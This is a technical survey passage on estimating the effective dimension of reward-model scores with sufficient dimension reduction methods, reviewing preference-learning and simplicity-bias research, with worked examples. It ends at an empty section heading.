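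Activations in a language model often have very unequal variances, with a few directions varying far more than the rest. This alone does not break the linearity condition, which holds for an elliptical distribution however elongated it is. But it causes trouble in practice, because standardising divides each direction by its standard deviation. A direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 is multiplied by 100, along with any error in the estimate. For activations with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct numbers to estimate. Li's argument for using sliced inverse regression in high dimensions requires the number of inputs to be small compared with the number of observations.

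Nonlinear relationships between activations are a more serious problem. Cook and Weisberg give an example with two inputs, where x₂ = x₁² plus a little noise and the outcome is x₁. In a slice where x₁ is near 2, x₂ is near 4, so the slice means trace a parabola. Sliced inverse regression then reports two directions of roughly equal strength, although the outcome depends on only one. Hidden states could easily contain relationships like this. If one direction represents whether a response is a refusal and another how apologetic it is, the second may vary widely among refusals and hardly at all elsewhere. Responses containing code may also form a cluster apart from ordinary conversation. Li advised analysts to remove outliers and separate the clusters first, but with thousands of overlapping topics it isn't clear what the clusters would be.

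Most low-dimensional projections of a high-dimensional dataset look nearly normal. Li cites this result, as do Cook and Li, and it implies that the linearity condition should hold approximately for most directions. But training shapes a reward model to use directions that separate good responses from bad ones, and projections onto those directions seem more likely than most to have two peaks or a long tail.

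Long tails can also violate the constant-variance condition. Suppose a few unusual texts produce large activations in every direction. Slices with extreme scores will then contain more of these texts, so even irrelevant inputs will have higher variance there. The variance method would falsely indicate that the score depends on those inputs, and the Hessian method might too.

The number of slices is a smaller concern. Li got almost the same results with 5, 10 and 20 slices, although Yang and Yang (2024), in *Golden Ratio-Based Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, describe the choice as an open and challenging question. The slice means, weighted by slice size, must average to zero, so H slices can reveal at most H − 1 directions. Finding 20 directions therefore requires at least 21 slices.

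The gradient outer product seems the safest of these methods for a reward model. It requires neither distributional condition, and modern networks mostly use activation functions that are smooth or have only isolated kinks.

### Weighting the gradients by the variance of the data

A gradient measures how much the score would change if the hidden state moved, not how much the hidden state actually moves. Add a third term to the example,

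r = 2h₁ + h₂² + 10h₃,

and suppose that h₃ has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The new term adds 0.01 to a variance of 6, so on these data it is negligible. But the gradient is now (2, 2h₂, 10, 0, …), and the eigenvalues of M are 104 and 4. The leading eigenvector points almost entirely along h₃, and the gap suggests that one direction is nearly enough. In fact, dropping the second eigenvector, h₂, would lose a third of the variance.

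The remedy is to measure each slope per standard deviation of the data. If Σ is the covariance matrix of h, the weighted matrix is

M_Σ = Σ^(1/2) M Σ^(1/2),

which is the gradient outer product for standardised inputs. The slope along h₃ becomes 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the two eigenvalues become 4.01 and 4. Li had a similar reason for judging estimated directions by how well their indices correlate with the true ones instead of by angle, since angles change when one rescales the inputs.

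For normal inputs, the variance lost by leaving out directions is at most the sum of their weighted eigenvalues, by the Poincaré inequality. In the original example, each eigenvalue is 4. Dropping h₁ loses 4 units of variance, but dropping h₂ loses only 2. An eigenvalue is therefore an upper bound on a direction's contribution and can be larger than the contribution.

The weighted matrix shows which directions explain the score on the present data, but the unweighted matrix is still worth computing because it can warn of directions that might dominate on other data. Here h₃ may be an undetermined direction with an arbitrary weight, and a policy that learned to raise it by one unit would gain ten points.

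### Choosing the number of directions

The simplest way to choose k is to sort the eigenvalues and look for a gap. In the original example, the eigenvalues of the gradient outer product are 4, 4, 0, 0 and so on, so k is clearly 2. But if the eigenvalues of a trained reward model decline gradually, there may be no gap, and k depends on the cutoff one chooses.

Li derived a significance test for sliced inverse regression. For normal inputs, if k directions are enough, n times the sum of the remaining d − k eigenvalues approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (d − k)(H − k − 1) degrees of freedom. The procedure starts at k = 0 and adds directions until the test no longer rejects. With 400 observations of the example and ten slices, the test statistic at k = 0 would be over 200, against a 5% threshold of about 113. At k = 1 only noise remains, so the procedure would usually end there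 with one direction, although the true number is two. The test can show whether a direction found by the method is real, but it can't detect directions the method has missed.

Cook and Weisberg suspected that this test would be unreliable for inputs that aren't normally distributed, and suggested a permutation test instead. The permutation test shuffles the outcomes to break any relationship with the inputs, recomputes the eigenvalues, and repeats this perhaps 99 times. If the real eigenvalues are larger than nearly all those from the shuffled data, the relationship is probably not due to chance.

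Significance is the wrong criterion for a reward model when the sample is very large, because almost any direction might have some tiny effect on the score, and enough data would make that effect significant. Validation error, the error on new data, comes closer to the definition of effective dimension. In the example, the best single direction leaves a third of the variance unexplained and two directions leave none, so the effective dimension is 2 unless one accepts leaving at least a third unexplained.

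Yang and Yang choose the number of directions, k, by minimising the validation error plus a penalty for each direction, using neural networks to fit the link function. To avoid training a network for every possible k, they first try values about 38% and 62% of the way through the range and then narrow the search. They prove that the penalised criterion selects the true number with probability approaching one as the sample grows. The proof assumes that using too few directions leaves at least a fixed amount of error. If a reward model has a long tail of weak directions, that amount could be too small to detect in a sample of ordinary size.

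The participation ratio avoids choosing a threshold. For eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … it is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Two equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 2, and eigenvalues of 4 and 0.04 give about 1.02. In the example with h₃, the unweighted eigenvalues of 104 and 4 give about 1.1, while the weighted ones give 2. The ratio can also be misleading when there are many small eigenvalues. One eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1 give a ratio of about 4, although the small ones make up half of the total. A ratio of 4 therefore doesn't mean that four directions would reproduce the score, and whether they do has to be checked on new data.

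## Applying the estimators to preference pairs and reward scores

In preference learning, one can apply these estimators to the annotators' labels or to the trained reward model's scores. Analysing the labels finds the hidden-state directions that people's choices depend on, while analysing the scores finds those that the model depends on. Comparing the two subspaces can show what the model leaves out.

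### Two targets

In the earlier toy example, people value 2a + c, where a is accuracy and c is candour, but the model's score is 2a + l, where l is length. With enough varied data, the labels would give the direction (2, 0, 1) in the coordinates (a, l, c), and the scores would give (2, 1, 0), about 37 degrees away. Comparing the two directions would show that the model wrongly ignores candour and rewards length.

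A reward model can depend on the same subspace as human preferences and still be wrong. Suppose people value extra length only up to 3 units, while the model rewards it up to 10. Human preferences and the model's scores depend on the same two directions, accuracy and length, but the model overrates long responses. Checking the model therefore requires comparing the link functions as well as the subspaces.

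The label analysis can also find only information that remains in the hidden state. If the earlier layers have discarded all information about candour, neither analysis will find a candour direction, and the two subspaces may still agree perfectly. Repeating the label analysis on the pretrained model's hidden states would help detect this kind of loss.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, come close to such a comparison at the last layer. They froze an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and fitted a new linear direction to choices by 200 participants in Community Alignment, a five-country preference dataset. The model's own head predicted 64% of held-out choices and the new direction about 67%. The gain was almost the same for participants whose choices were not used in the fit. The final hidden state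 therefore contained useful information that the head did not use, although part of the gap may reflect differences between these annotators and those behind the model's original training data.

Eldagla and colleagues also let rewards differ between participants, using up to 20 basis directions, but this did not measurably change accuracy. The result doesn't show that one direction is enough to describe shared preferences, because every reward in the experiment was a linear function of the hidden state, and a linear function depends on only one direction.

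Working out what the directions represent may be harder than finding them. To interpret the new direction, Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for named concepts, which they derived from contrasting texts written by a language model. When a different language model wrote the texts, the concept directions changed by more than the alignments the researchers were trying to measure.

### What binary labels can reveal

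When the outcome is a class label, sliced inverse regression uses the classes as its slices (*Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding*, 2021). A preference label has two values, so there are two slices and the method can find at most one direction. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) warn in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification* that this limit can make classification less accurate.

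For preference pairs, one can work out what that direction is. Let z be the chosen response's hidden state minus the rejected one's. If the chosen response always came first, every label would be the same and there would be nothing to predict. Each pair therefore enters the data in both orders, as z with the label +1 and as −z with the label −1. The slice means are μ and −μ, where μ is the mean of z, and the method returns

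b ∝ Σ⁻¹μ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of z. Suppose the chosen response is on average 0.5 units more accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.9 units longer, with a standard deviation of 3, and that the two gaps are uncorrelated. Then b is (2, 0.1). The average gap is larger for length, but length is a much noisier guide to people's choices, so it gets a twentieth of the weight.

One direction is enough if the differences are normally distributed, with opposite means and the same covariance under the two labels. Chen and colleagues prove that the direction Σ⁻¹μ then contains all the information about the label. The probability of each choice is then also exactly a logistic function of b·z, so a linear reward head trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on a frozen network would estimate the same direction.

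More directions may matter when the reward is a nonlinear function of the hidden state. Suppose people like responses of length 3 best, and an annotator prefers length 3 to length 1 in one pair and length 3 to length 5 in another. Length decided both choices, but the differences in length (preferred minus rejected) are +2 and −2, which average to zero, so sliced inverse regression does not detect its effect.

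Methods that use variances don't help if they are given only the differences. *Dimension Reduction in Binary Response Regression* (Cook and Lee, 1999) studied four methods for binary outcomes: sliced inverse regression, principal Hessian directions, the sliced average variance estimate, and a new method based on the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices. When every pair appears in both orders, the classes have identical covariance matrices, because z and −z vary in the same way. The new method therefore finds no directions, and the principal Hessian directions method also finds none. The sliced average variance estimate finds only Σ⁻¹μ again.

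The difference between two hidden states is not enough here, because whether extra length helps depends on how long the responses already are. The method needs both hidden states, or equivalently their difference and their sum. In the example, the sums are 4 and 8. The covariance between difference and sum is −4 when the annotator chooses the first response and +4 when the annotator chooses the second, so a method that compares covariances can detect length. Using both hidden states doubles the number of inputs, to 8,192 for a hidden state with 4,096 entries.

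Some methods do not rely on slice means. *Distributed estimation of principal support vector machines for sufficient dimension reduction* (2019) describes one that fits a series of boundaries between the classes, each with a different weighting of errors on the two labels, and combines their directions. Another option is to train a nonlinear predictor of the label and compute its gradient outer product. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) does this with language-model activations, using recursive feature machines, but its labels mark the presence of a concept, not a preference.

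All of these methods need many labels, since each comparison provides at most one bit of information and annotators often disagree. In experiments by Eldagla and colleagues, an earlier method called LoRe reached 99.5% accuracy on the training pairs but only 61% on held-out pairs, which was lower than the accuracy of the model's original head. Their method, which penalised large weights, reached 72.5% on the training pairs and 67% on held-out pairs.

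Reward scores are much easier to work with than preference pairs. They are continuous, so one can divide them into as many slices as the data allow. They contain no annotator noise, and anyone who has the model's weights can score more responses with little compute.

### A procedure for measuring the score's effective dimension

The first step is to choose a layer earlier than the final hidden state, where a linear head makes the answer trivially one direction. Nadaf found that in the Skywork model the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses, measured along the head's weight vector, reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. A layer near the middle would come before most of that separation.

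To estimate a subspace, one can next split the prompts into two halves and, on the first half, compute the gradient of each response's score with respect to the hidden state at the chosen layer. The leading k eigenvectors of the variance-weighted gradient outer product span the candidate subspace. Let P be the projection onto this subspace, computed in standardised coordinates so that the parts of the hidden state inside and outside it are uncorrelated.

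To test the subspace, take a response A from the second half and another response B as a donor. Keep A's activations inside the subspace and use B's outside it:

h′ = P h_A + (I − P) h_B.

The rest of the network then runs on h′. If the k directions are sufficient, the new score r′ should equal A's original score r, regardless of which donor is used. Rerunning the network is essential because a component's apparent contribution to the score can be a poor guide to its causal effect. Nadaf ranked the components of two reward models by apparent contribution and by causal effect. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

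The changes in score also show how much variance the subspace explains. If the parts inside and outside it are independent, the share is

1 − E[(r − r′)²] / (2 Var(r)).

The formula has a factor of 2 because the mean squared change between r and r′ counts the variance of the missing part twice, once from A and once from the donor. In the earlier example, r = 2h₁ + h₂² with standard normal inputs, keeping only h₁ gives a mean squared change of 4. The variance of r is 6, so the formula gives two thirds. This matches the earlier result that the best single direction leaves a third of the variance unexplained.

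Pairwise agreement tests whether the subspace preserves rankings. Both responses to a prompt should get the same donor, so that their states differ only inside the subspace at that layer. Agreement is the fraction of pairs that the new scores rank in the same order as the original scores, with 50% as the chance level. The new rankings should be compared with the model's original rankings, not the annotators', because a good subspace has to reproduce the model's mistakes too.

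Changing only the last token's state can make a useless subspace look sufficient, because later attention layers may recover information about A from the other tokens. Replacing the last token's state completely, which amounts to k = 0, measures this effect. If the score still keeps 80% of its variance, a subspace that keeps 85% has added little. Replacing the states of all tokens avoids the problem but requires a way to match tokens between responses of different lengths.

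The combined state h′ may also be unlike anything the network normally produces. If so, the new score could be an artefact. Nadaf's library checks for this by measuring how far a modified activation lies from ordinary ones, relative to their covariance. It flags distant activations and separates those that barely change the score from those that change it a lot.

Any result also needs a comparison with other subspaces of the same size. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) is a good example, although it studies a language model's accuracy gain from reinforcement learning, not a reward model. Swapping an eight-dimensional part of the activations between the original and trained models removes or transfers a large part of the gain. Random subspaces and the eight directions of largest variance have much smaller effects. A single direction removes 22% of the gain, less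 than all eight.

The last step is to repeat the test on responses from a policy trained against the reward model. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) explains why results on the reference policy's responses may not carry over. The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights the reference policy's probability of each response by e^(r/β), so it concentrates on high-scoring responses. A reward model with a small average error on the reference policy's responses can still be inaccurate on these high-scoring ones.

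In the earlier score 2h₁ + h₂² + 10h₃, the first two directions explained nearly all the variance because h₃ hardly varied. If training raises the standard deviation of h₃ from 0.01 to 1 and leaves the other inputs unchanged, those two directions explain only 6 of 106 units of variance, or about 6%. It is therefore worth testing the old subspace on the new responses before estimating another, since a drop like this would show that the policy has started to use a direction that hardly mattered before.

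### Decomposed Reward Models

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compute the difference z for 550,000 preference pairs using a frozen network, apply principal component analysis to these differences, and use each component as a separate reward head. They call the result Decomposed Reward Models.

Their justification starts from the Bradley-Terry objective for a linear head w, with a penalty λ on its size:

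J(w) = E[log σ(w·z)] − λ‖w‖².

When w·z is small, the gradient of J is approximately

½μ − ¼E[zzᵀ]w − 2λw.

Luo and colleagues centre the differences, which makes μ zero, and write c for the constant −¼. Setting the gradient to zero gives E[zzᵀ]w = (2λ/c)w. This is the eigenvector equation for the covariance matrix, which principal component analysis solves. Luo and colleagues describe the connection as approximate.

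The derivation has a more serious problem, which is the sign of c. Since c is −¼, the eigenvalue would have to be −8λ, but a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The only solution is w = 0. Centring causes this, because μ is the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. Without it, no linear head can achieve a lower average loss than a head that gives every response the same score. Keeping μ in the equation gives

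w = 2(E[zzᵀ] + 8λI)⁻¹μ,

which is the direction from sliced inverse regression with an added penalty on large weights.

Principal component analysis also makes almost no use of the labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so E[zzᵀ] would be the same with random labels. Luo and colleagues used the default settings of a standard software package, which centre the data. Centring subtracts μμᵀ from this matrix, so the labels affect the result only by reducing the variance along the average preference, μ.

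The components therefore describe how paired responses differ, which may have little to do with what people prefer. In the example above, the standard deviation is 0.5 for accuracy gaps and 3 for length gaps, so the first component is length. If the gaps are normally distributed, picking the longer response correctly predicts 62% of people's choices, while the label direction (2, 0.1) predicts 85%.

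Even so, the first component performed well in the experiments. On RewardBench, it scored 0.735 with a Gemma-2B network, against 0.733 for a head trained on the same data, and 0.869 with Llama3-8B, against 0.862. This is probably because both networks came from reward models. Their training had already separated chosen and rejected responses along a reward direction, so the differences probably varied most along a direction close to it. With an ordinary language model, there is less reason to expect the direction of largest variance to predict preferences.

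Later components seemed to specialise. On RPR, a test set of preferences that depend on context, Luo and colleagues report the best of the top 100 component heads for each category. For humour on Gemma-2B, the best component scored 0.964 and the trained head 0.690. But each category has only just over 80 examples. If 100 heads guessed at random on 80 examples, each head's accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 0.056, and the best would score roughly 0.64. Selection alone can't explain a score of 0.964, but it favours the components in every category, because the best of 100 is compared with a single trained head. On Llama3-8B, the best component's lead in scientific rigour, 0.964 to 0.940, is a difference of about two examples.

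A fairer comparison from the same experiments gives each method 100 heads and five labelled examples per category to set their weights. On Gemma-2B, the components averaged 0.900 across the RPR categories, compared with 0.848 for the better of two sets of random heads and 0.714 for the single trained head. Random heads therefore achieved more than two thirds of the components' improvement over the trained head. The components had a clearer advantage on Llama3-8B, where they averaged 0.931, compared with 0.875 for the better random set and 0.844 for the trained head.

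Luo and colleagues found that performance levelled off beyond about 100 heads. Any weighted sum of the heads still uses one direction of the final hidden state, so this plateau isn't an estimate of the effective dimension of a reward score. The number of heads affects only how well that direction can suit different categories.

### A single index that need not be a direction

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that preference optimisation leads to a single-index model even if the relationship between reward gaps and choices is unknown. The index in this result is not a direction of a hidden state, though the subtitle might suggest so by describing a language model as "secretly a single-index model".

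Kallus assumes that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₀ is some increasing function of the gap in their true rewards, but does not assume that the function is logistic. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed budget for departing from the reference policy. When KL divergence measures that departure, the optimal policy π* satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

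For two responses to the same prompt, the last term cancels. The probability of preferring y₁ therefore depends only on the index

t = log(π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π*(y₀ | x) / π_ref(y₀ | x)).

If the optimal policy makes y₁ four times as likely as the reference policy does, and y₀ half as likely, then t = log(4 / 0.5) = log 8, or about 2.1. With a logistic link and β = 1, people would prefer y₁ with 89% probability. If the link is unknown, we know only that a larger t cannot make people less likely to prefer y₁.

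This index is one number, but it can be any function of the text that the policy class can represent. It might depend on one direction of a hidden state or on all 4,096. Any model that scores two responses separately and predicts the choice from the difference in scores has a single index in this sense, so the result does not limit the number of input directions.

The result also requires the class of policies being trained to include the optimal policy. The index is generally not identifiable, since another index with a different link can fit the same choices. Kallus shows that comparisons among three or more responses can largely remove this ambiguity. The index gap between the first and third responses must equal the gap between the first and second plus the gap between the second and third. When the available responses are varied enough, only rescaling the index preserves this property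 for all of them.

### Whether anyone has measured it

No published study appears to have used sufficient dimension reduction to estimate how many directions a large reward model's score depends on, or to have carried out the full procedure above. Several studies have done parts of it. Nadaf swaps activations between preferred and dispreferred responses and reruns the reward model, but replaces the output of whole attention or feedforward layers rather than an estimated subspace. Eldagla and colleagues estimate a direction from labels, but only for a linear reward at the final layer.

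*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trains reward models to compress their inputs into a representation that still predicts preferences, and uses that representation to detect reward hacking. Because the training forces this compression, the paper can't show whether ordinary reward models become low-dimensional by themselves. Reward models that score responses through sparse features raise a similar problem, since their design limits what the score can use.

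Higuchi and colleagues prove that a two-layer reward network can find the one direction on which the true reward depends. Their proof assumes normally distributed inputs and noisy numerical ratings instead of preference pairs. They leave rewards that depend on several directions to future work.

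## Why training could leave a reward model with few directions

No direct measurement is available, but theorems about simple networks and experiments with image classifiers give several reasons to expect that training would leave a reward model dependent on only a few input directions. Most of these reasons hold only under conditions that preference data may not meet.

### Networks can find a small subspace if there is one

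*Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Xu and Yu, 2025) studies regression problems in which the average outcome depends on k unknown directions of the input. The network's first layer can pass on only k directions. As the later layers grow wider and deeper, the network with the lowest expected squared error passes on exactly the right subspace, called the central mean subspace. With enough data, the network that best fits a sample comes arbitrarily close to the same subspace. The proof assumes that the link function is fairly smooth and that every wrong subspace reduces accuracy, but it does not assume linearity or normality. In simulations with ten inputs, eight true directions and 2,000 observations, the network's average error was 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 2. The best of five older methods had an error of 0.34, and sliced inverse regression had 1.41.

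The first layer uses k directions here because Xu and Yu restrict it to k. Without that restriction, they prove only that the directions it passes on include the right ones, which would also be true if it passed on every direction. A small simulation was more encouraging. The outcome was (x₁ − 2x₂)³ plus noise, with ten inputs, and the first layer's strongest direction was close to the true one even when the layer could use all ten.

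Xu and Yu's theorems describe the best-fitting network, which gradient descent may not find. Zhang, Wang and colleagues analyse the training itself in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026). They assume normally distributed inputs and an outcome that is a noiseless polynomial in a few directions. Under these assumptions, a two-layer network trained one layer at a time can learn the function with a number of samples that grows only slightly faster than d, the number of input variables. No method could do much better, and kernel regression can need d² samples or more.

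Early in this training, each step multiplies every hidden unit's weights by roughly the same matrix, a weighted covariance similar to the one used in principal Hessian directions. Repeated multiplication strengthens the directions with the largest eigenvalues relative to the others. If two true directions have eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5, the weaker one's relative strength halves at every step, falling to a sixteenth of its original value after four steps and about a millionth after 20. Stopping too early leaves sampling noise in the weights, while continuing too long turns all the hidden units towards the strongest direction. For 4,096 inputs and these eigenvalues, the best stopping time in the analysis is about four steps. Zhang and colleagues believe that training both layers together can lead to a suitable stopping time automatically, but they do not prove it.

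The matrix must also capture every true direction. With squared loss, it misses h₁ in the earlier example r = 2h₁ + h₂², just as principal Hessian directions do. Using a different loss function can often fix such failures.

Training can also lose directions by merging those that are close together. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, consider an outcome that is a sum of k terms, each with its own direction. About k log k hidden units are enough to find all the directions if they are at right angles, but if they are too similar, the units can settle on their average instead. The similarity at which this starts falls as k grows. A network might therefore merge two related qualities, such as clarity and conciseness, into one direction.

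These results all assume that the true function depends on few directions, so they don't show that a reward model should. If people's preferences depended on 400 directions of the hidden state, a network that satisfied Xu and Yu's conditions would recover all 400. Lee and colleagues defend their own low-rank assumption by citing findings that a few latent factors often govern how preferences vary, but those findings are mostly about differences between people. The theorems also use numerical outcomes instead of preference pairs.

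### One strong feature can crowd out the others

Training might produce a reward model that depends on fewer input directions than people's preferences do. The Bradley-Terry loss falls when the model predicts preferences correctly, whichever features it uses, so once the model has learned one good predictor, the gradient for learning others is weaker. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses it.

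Suppose that in every preference pair the chosen response is 3 units better in style and 1 unit more accurate. The reward is a weighted sum of the two features, and both weights start at zero. The gradient for the accuracy weight is then

1 − σ(lead),

where the lead is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. It is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.007 once the lead reaches five points, most of which comes from style. After 1,000 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, the style weight is about 2.07 and the accuracy weight 0.69. If the pairs had differed only in accuracy, the same training would have raised the accuracy weight to 4.57.

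If two responses have equal style and one is a unit more accurate, the model trained on both features predicts a 67% chance that people prefer the more accurate one, while the model trained on accuracy alone predicts 99%. If the more accurate response is also three units worse in style, the first model predicts a chance below 1% that people prefer it.

The reward in this example depends on one direction of the two-feature input in either case, but starvation can reduce the number of directions at an earlier layer. Suppose that style is a linear function of one direction at that layer and accuracy is a nonlinear function of another. Suppose also that style and accuracy vary independently across responses, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. With the weights above, accuracy contributes only about 1% of the score's variance. The score strictly depends on two directions, but its effective dimension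 is 1 if we allow 5% of the variance to go unexplained.

*Gradient Starvation* includes a similar experiment with a nonlinear network and two interlocking, curved classes of points. When no straight line separated the classes, the network used both coordinates. Shifting the classes slightly made them separable by a narrow margin, and the network then relied almost entirely on one coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this. Penalising the size of the network's outputs did, because it stopped the stronger feature from growing so large. The paper also proves that, in very wide networks that behave almost linearly in their parameters, making one feature stronger reduces the network's response to a weaker one when training couples the two.

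Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, come closer to counting directions. They call a model simplicity-biased if a few input directions determine its output even though the remaining directions hold enough information to predict the label. They use the donor swap described above for reward models to test whether a few directions determine the output. They also prove that training a very wide network with one hidden layer can converge to a network that uses only a single input, if that input separates the classes linearly and the inputs are independent given the class. This can happen no matter how many other inputs could predict the class through a nonlinear rule.

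Their experiments froze a pretrained image network with 2,048 output features and trained a small head with 100 hidden units:

| Task | Directions kept | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% |
| Land birds and water birds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% |
| Photographs, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% |

In each case, a new model trained on the other directions still predicted the labels well. This is probably the best evidence that a small head on a rich pretrained network can leave most of the network's information unused. The swap seldom changed the predicted class, but it changed the head's outputs by 25% to 34%. So a few directions could be enough to preserve a classifier's decisions but not to reproduce a reward model's scores.

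It is sometimes possible to find networks that use the neglected features. In a 2020 experiment, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half identified the class perfectly. Networks ignored the photograph, even with larger models, regularisation and ensembles. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this experiment and describes a way to find networks that use the photograph.

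### How far this applies to preference data

The starvation example assumes that style predicts every label. If one pair in ten differed only in accuracy, style could not reduce the loss on those pairs, so they would keep producing a gradient. After the same 1,000 steps, the model would give the more accurate of two equally stylish responses a probability of about 91% instead of 67%.

Human choices are also much harder to predict than the labels in these image tasks. The best linear direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to a reward model's final hidden state predicted only about 67% of people's held-out choices. When labels are this noisy, the linear reward with the lowest expected loss gives some weight to every feature that adds information. Starvation would then matter mainly if training stopped before the weaker features had reached those weights.

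Reward-model training tends to be short. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model, describes one pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples, followed by a stage with about 350,000 better ones. A second pass over the same data made performance collapse because the model had memorised the pairs.

How much a short training run leaves unlearned depends partly on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) explains that in a simple two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns components one by one, from strongest to weakest. The time each component takes is inversely proportional to its strength, so one that is a tenth as strong takes ten times as long. An idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser, learns the components in parallel. But Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) show in *From Parallel to Sequential* that noise from small training batches can restore the one-by-one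 order, and their experiments on language models support this.

*Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between class means, then covariances, then more complicated statistics. For preference pairs, sliced inverse regression would find roughly the difference in means. *Position* cautions, however, that the learning order may arise because networks learn frequent patterns first and simple patterns happen to be common. If so, a network might learn a rare, simple preference later than a common, complicated one.

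Models should learn weaker features when trained on larger datasets. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, which favors a more complex model only if it shortens the description of the data by more than it lengthens the description of the model. Suppose a feature lowers the loss by 0.001 per pair and lengthens the model's description by 500 units. On 80,000 pairs, it shortens the data's description by only 80 units, so the theory predicts that the model won't learn it. On 4 million pairs, the reduction is 4,000 units, so the theory predicts that it will. Marty and colleagues found that networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from shortcuts to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

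More data does not help if a shortcut actually predicts the labels. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a reward model trained on the Skywork preference dataset learned surface cues that are associated with the chosen responses in that dataset, so more pairs of the same kind would reinforce those cues.

### Small differences get small updates

As noted earlier, pairs with similar hidden states produce small updates to the head, even when the model gets them wrong. *When Distance Distracts* extends this to the whole network:

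size of update ≤ K · (1 − σ(lead)) · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖.

For the head alone, K is 1 and the relation is exact. If the model is undecided about two pairs whose hidden states are 10 units and 1 unit apart, the head's updates have sizes of 5 and 0.5. For the layers beneath, the relation is an upper bound that assumes similar hidden states respond similarly to weight changes. In measurements on real pairs with nearly the same prediction error, those with hidden states further apart also had larger gradients.

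Two programs that differ by one fatal error may have almost identical hidden states, while those of a refusal and a harmful answer usually lie far apart. Over many updates, training could therefore favour the directions that separate refusals from answers. NormBT, a proposed remedy, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden states, relative to a running average. The researchers tested it with two language models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 points across all four combinations of model and dataset, and the average over all categories rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Accuracy fell in some other categories, including by about two points on chat for one combination.

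The gains were largest for pairs with similar hidden states, which suggests that ordinary training had left useful distinctions unlearned. The experiments did not count directions, so NormBT may have added new directions to the score or only improved the weights on directions the score already used.

### One score for people who disagree

Disagreement between annotators might also favour a smaller representation. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider a reward model that first converts each response into an embedding, a list of d numbers, and then into a score. They compare its loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows what share of people prefer each response in every pair. The excess splits exactly into two parts:

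excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss arises when people distinguish between responses that the embedding does not separate. Even when the embedding separates the responses, the scores can fail to fit people's preferences between them, which produces the agreement cost.

In the paper's main example, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This can happen if three equal groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. The responses have two binary features, (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. An embedding that keeps only the first feature gives A and C the same value, so the model predicts an even split between them. Keeping both features distinguishes all three responses, but no set of scores can fit the preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-thirds preference requires a score difference of log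 2, or about 0.69. A would have to score 0.69 above B, B the same amount above C, and C the same amount above A. These three differences must add up to zero for any set of scores, but here they add up to 2.08.

Dong and colleagues argue that an embedding with more dimensions reduces the embedding loss but exposes more of these cycles, so an intermediate dimension may be best. They tested this on ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench), using embeddings from general-purpose sentence encoders, not trained reward models. In all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension increased. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, though they say only that this may be true for MT-Bench.

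This is weaker evidence for few directions than it looks. In the three-response example, the best scores are equal for all three responses, which gives an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison with either embedding. This is all embedding loss with the smaller embedding and all agreement cost with the larger one. More generally, if each embedding contains the one before it, as the theory assumes, a model with a larger embedding can reproduce the scores of a model with a smaller one, so the lowest achievable total loss cannot rise with dimension. A minimum at an intermediate dimension must then come from how the scores were fitted. With limited data, a smaller embedding could also help by reducing overfitting, but that would be true even without disagreement.

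Training does not necessarily find the best dimension either. Dong and colleagues prove that repeatedly updating the embedding and the reward, while shifting the data towards high-scoring responses, is not guaranteed to reduce either part of the excess loss. In a simulation of ten such rounds, the total excess loss rose.

Disagreement among annotators can still make a reward model ignore features, whatever the size of its embedding. In the cyclic example, the best score depends on neither feature, although every group has a clear ranking. The same happens if half of the annotators like long responses and the other half dislike them equally. The pooled preference for the longer response is then 50%, so the best score does not depend on length.

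### Reasons to expect many directions

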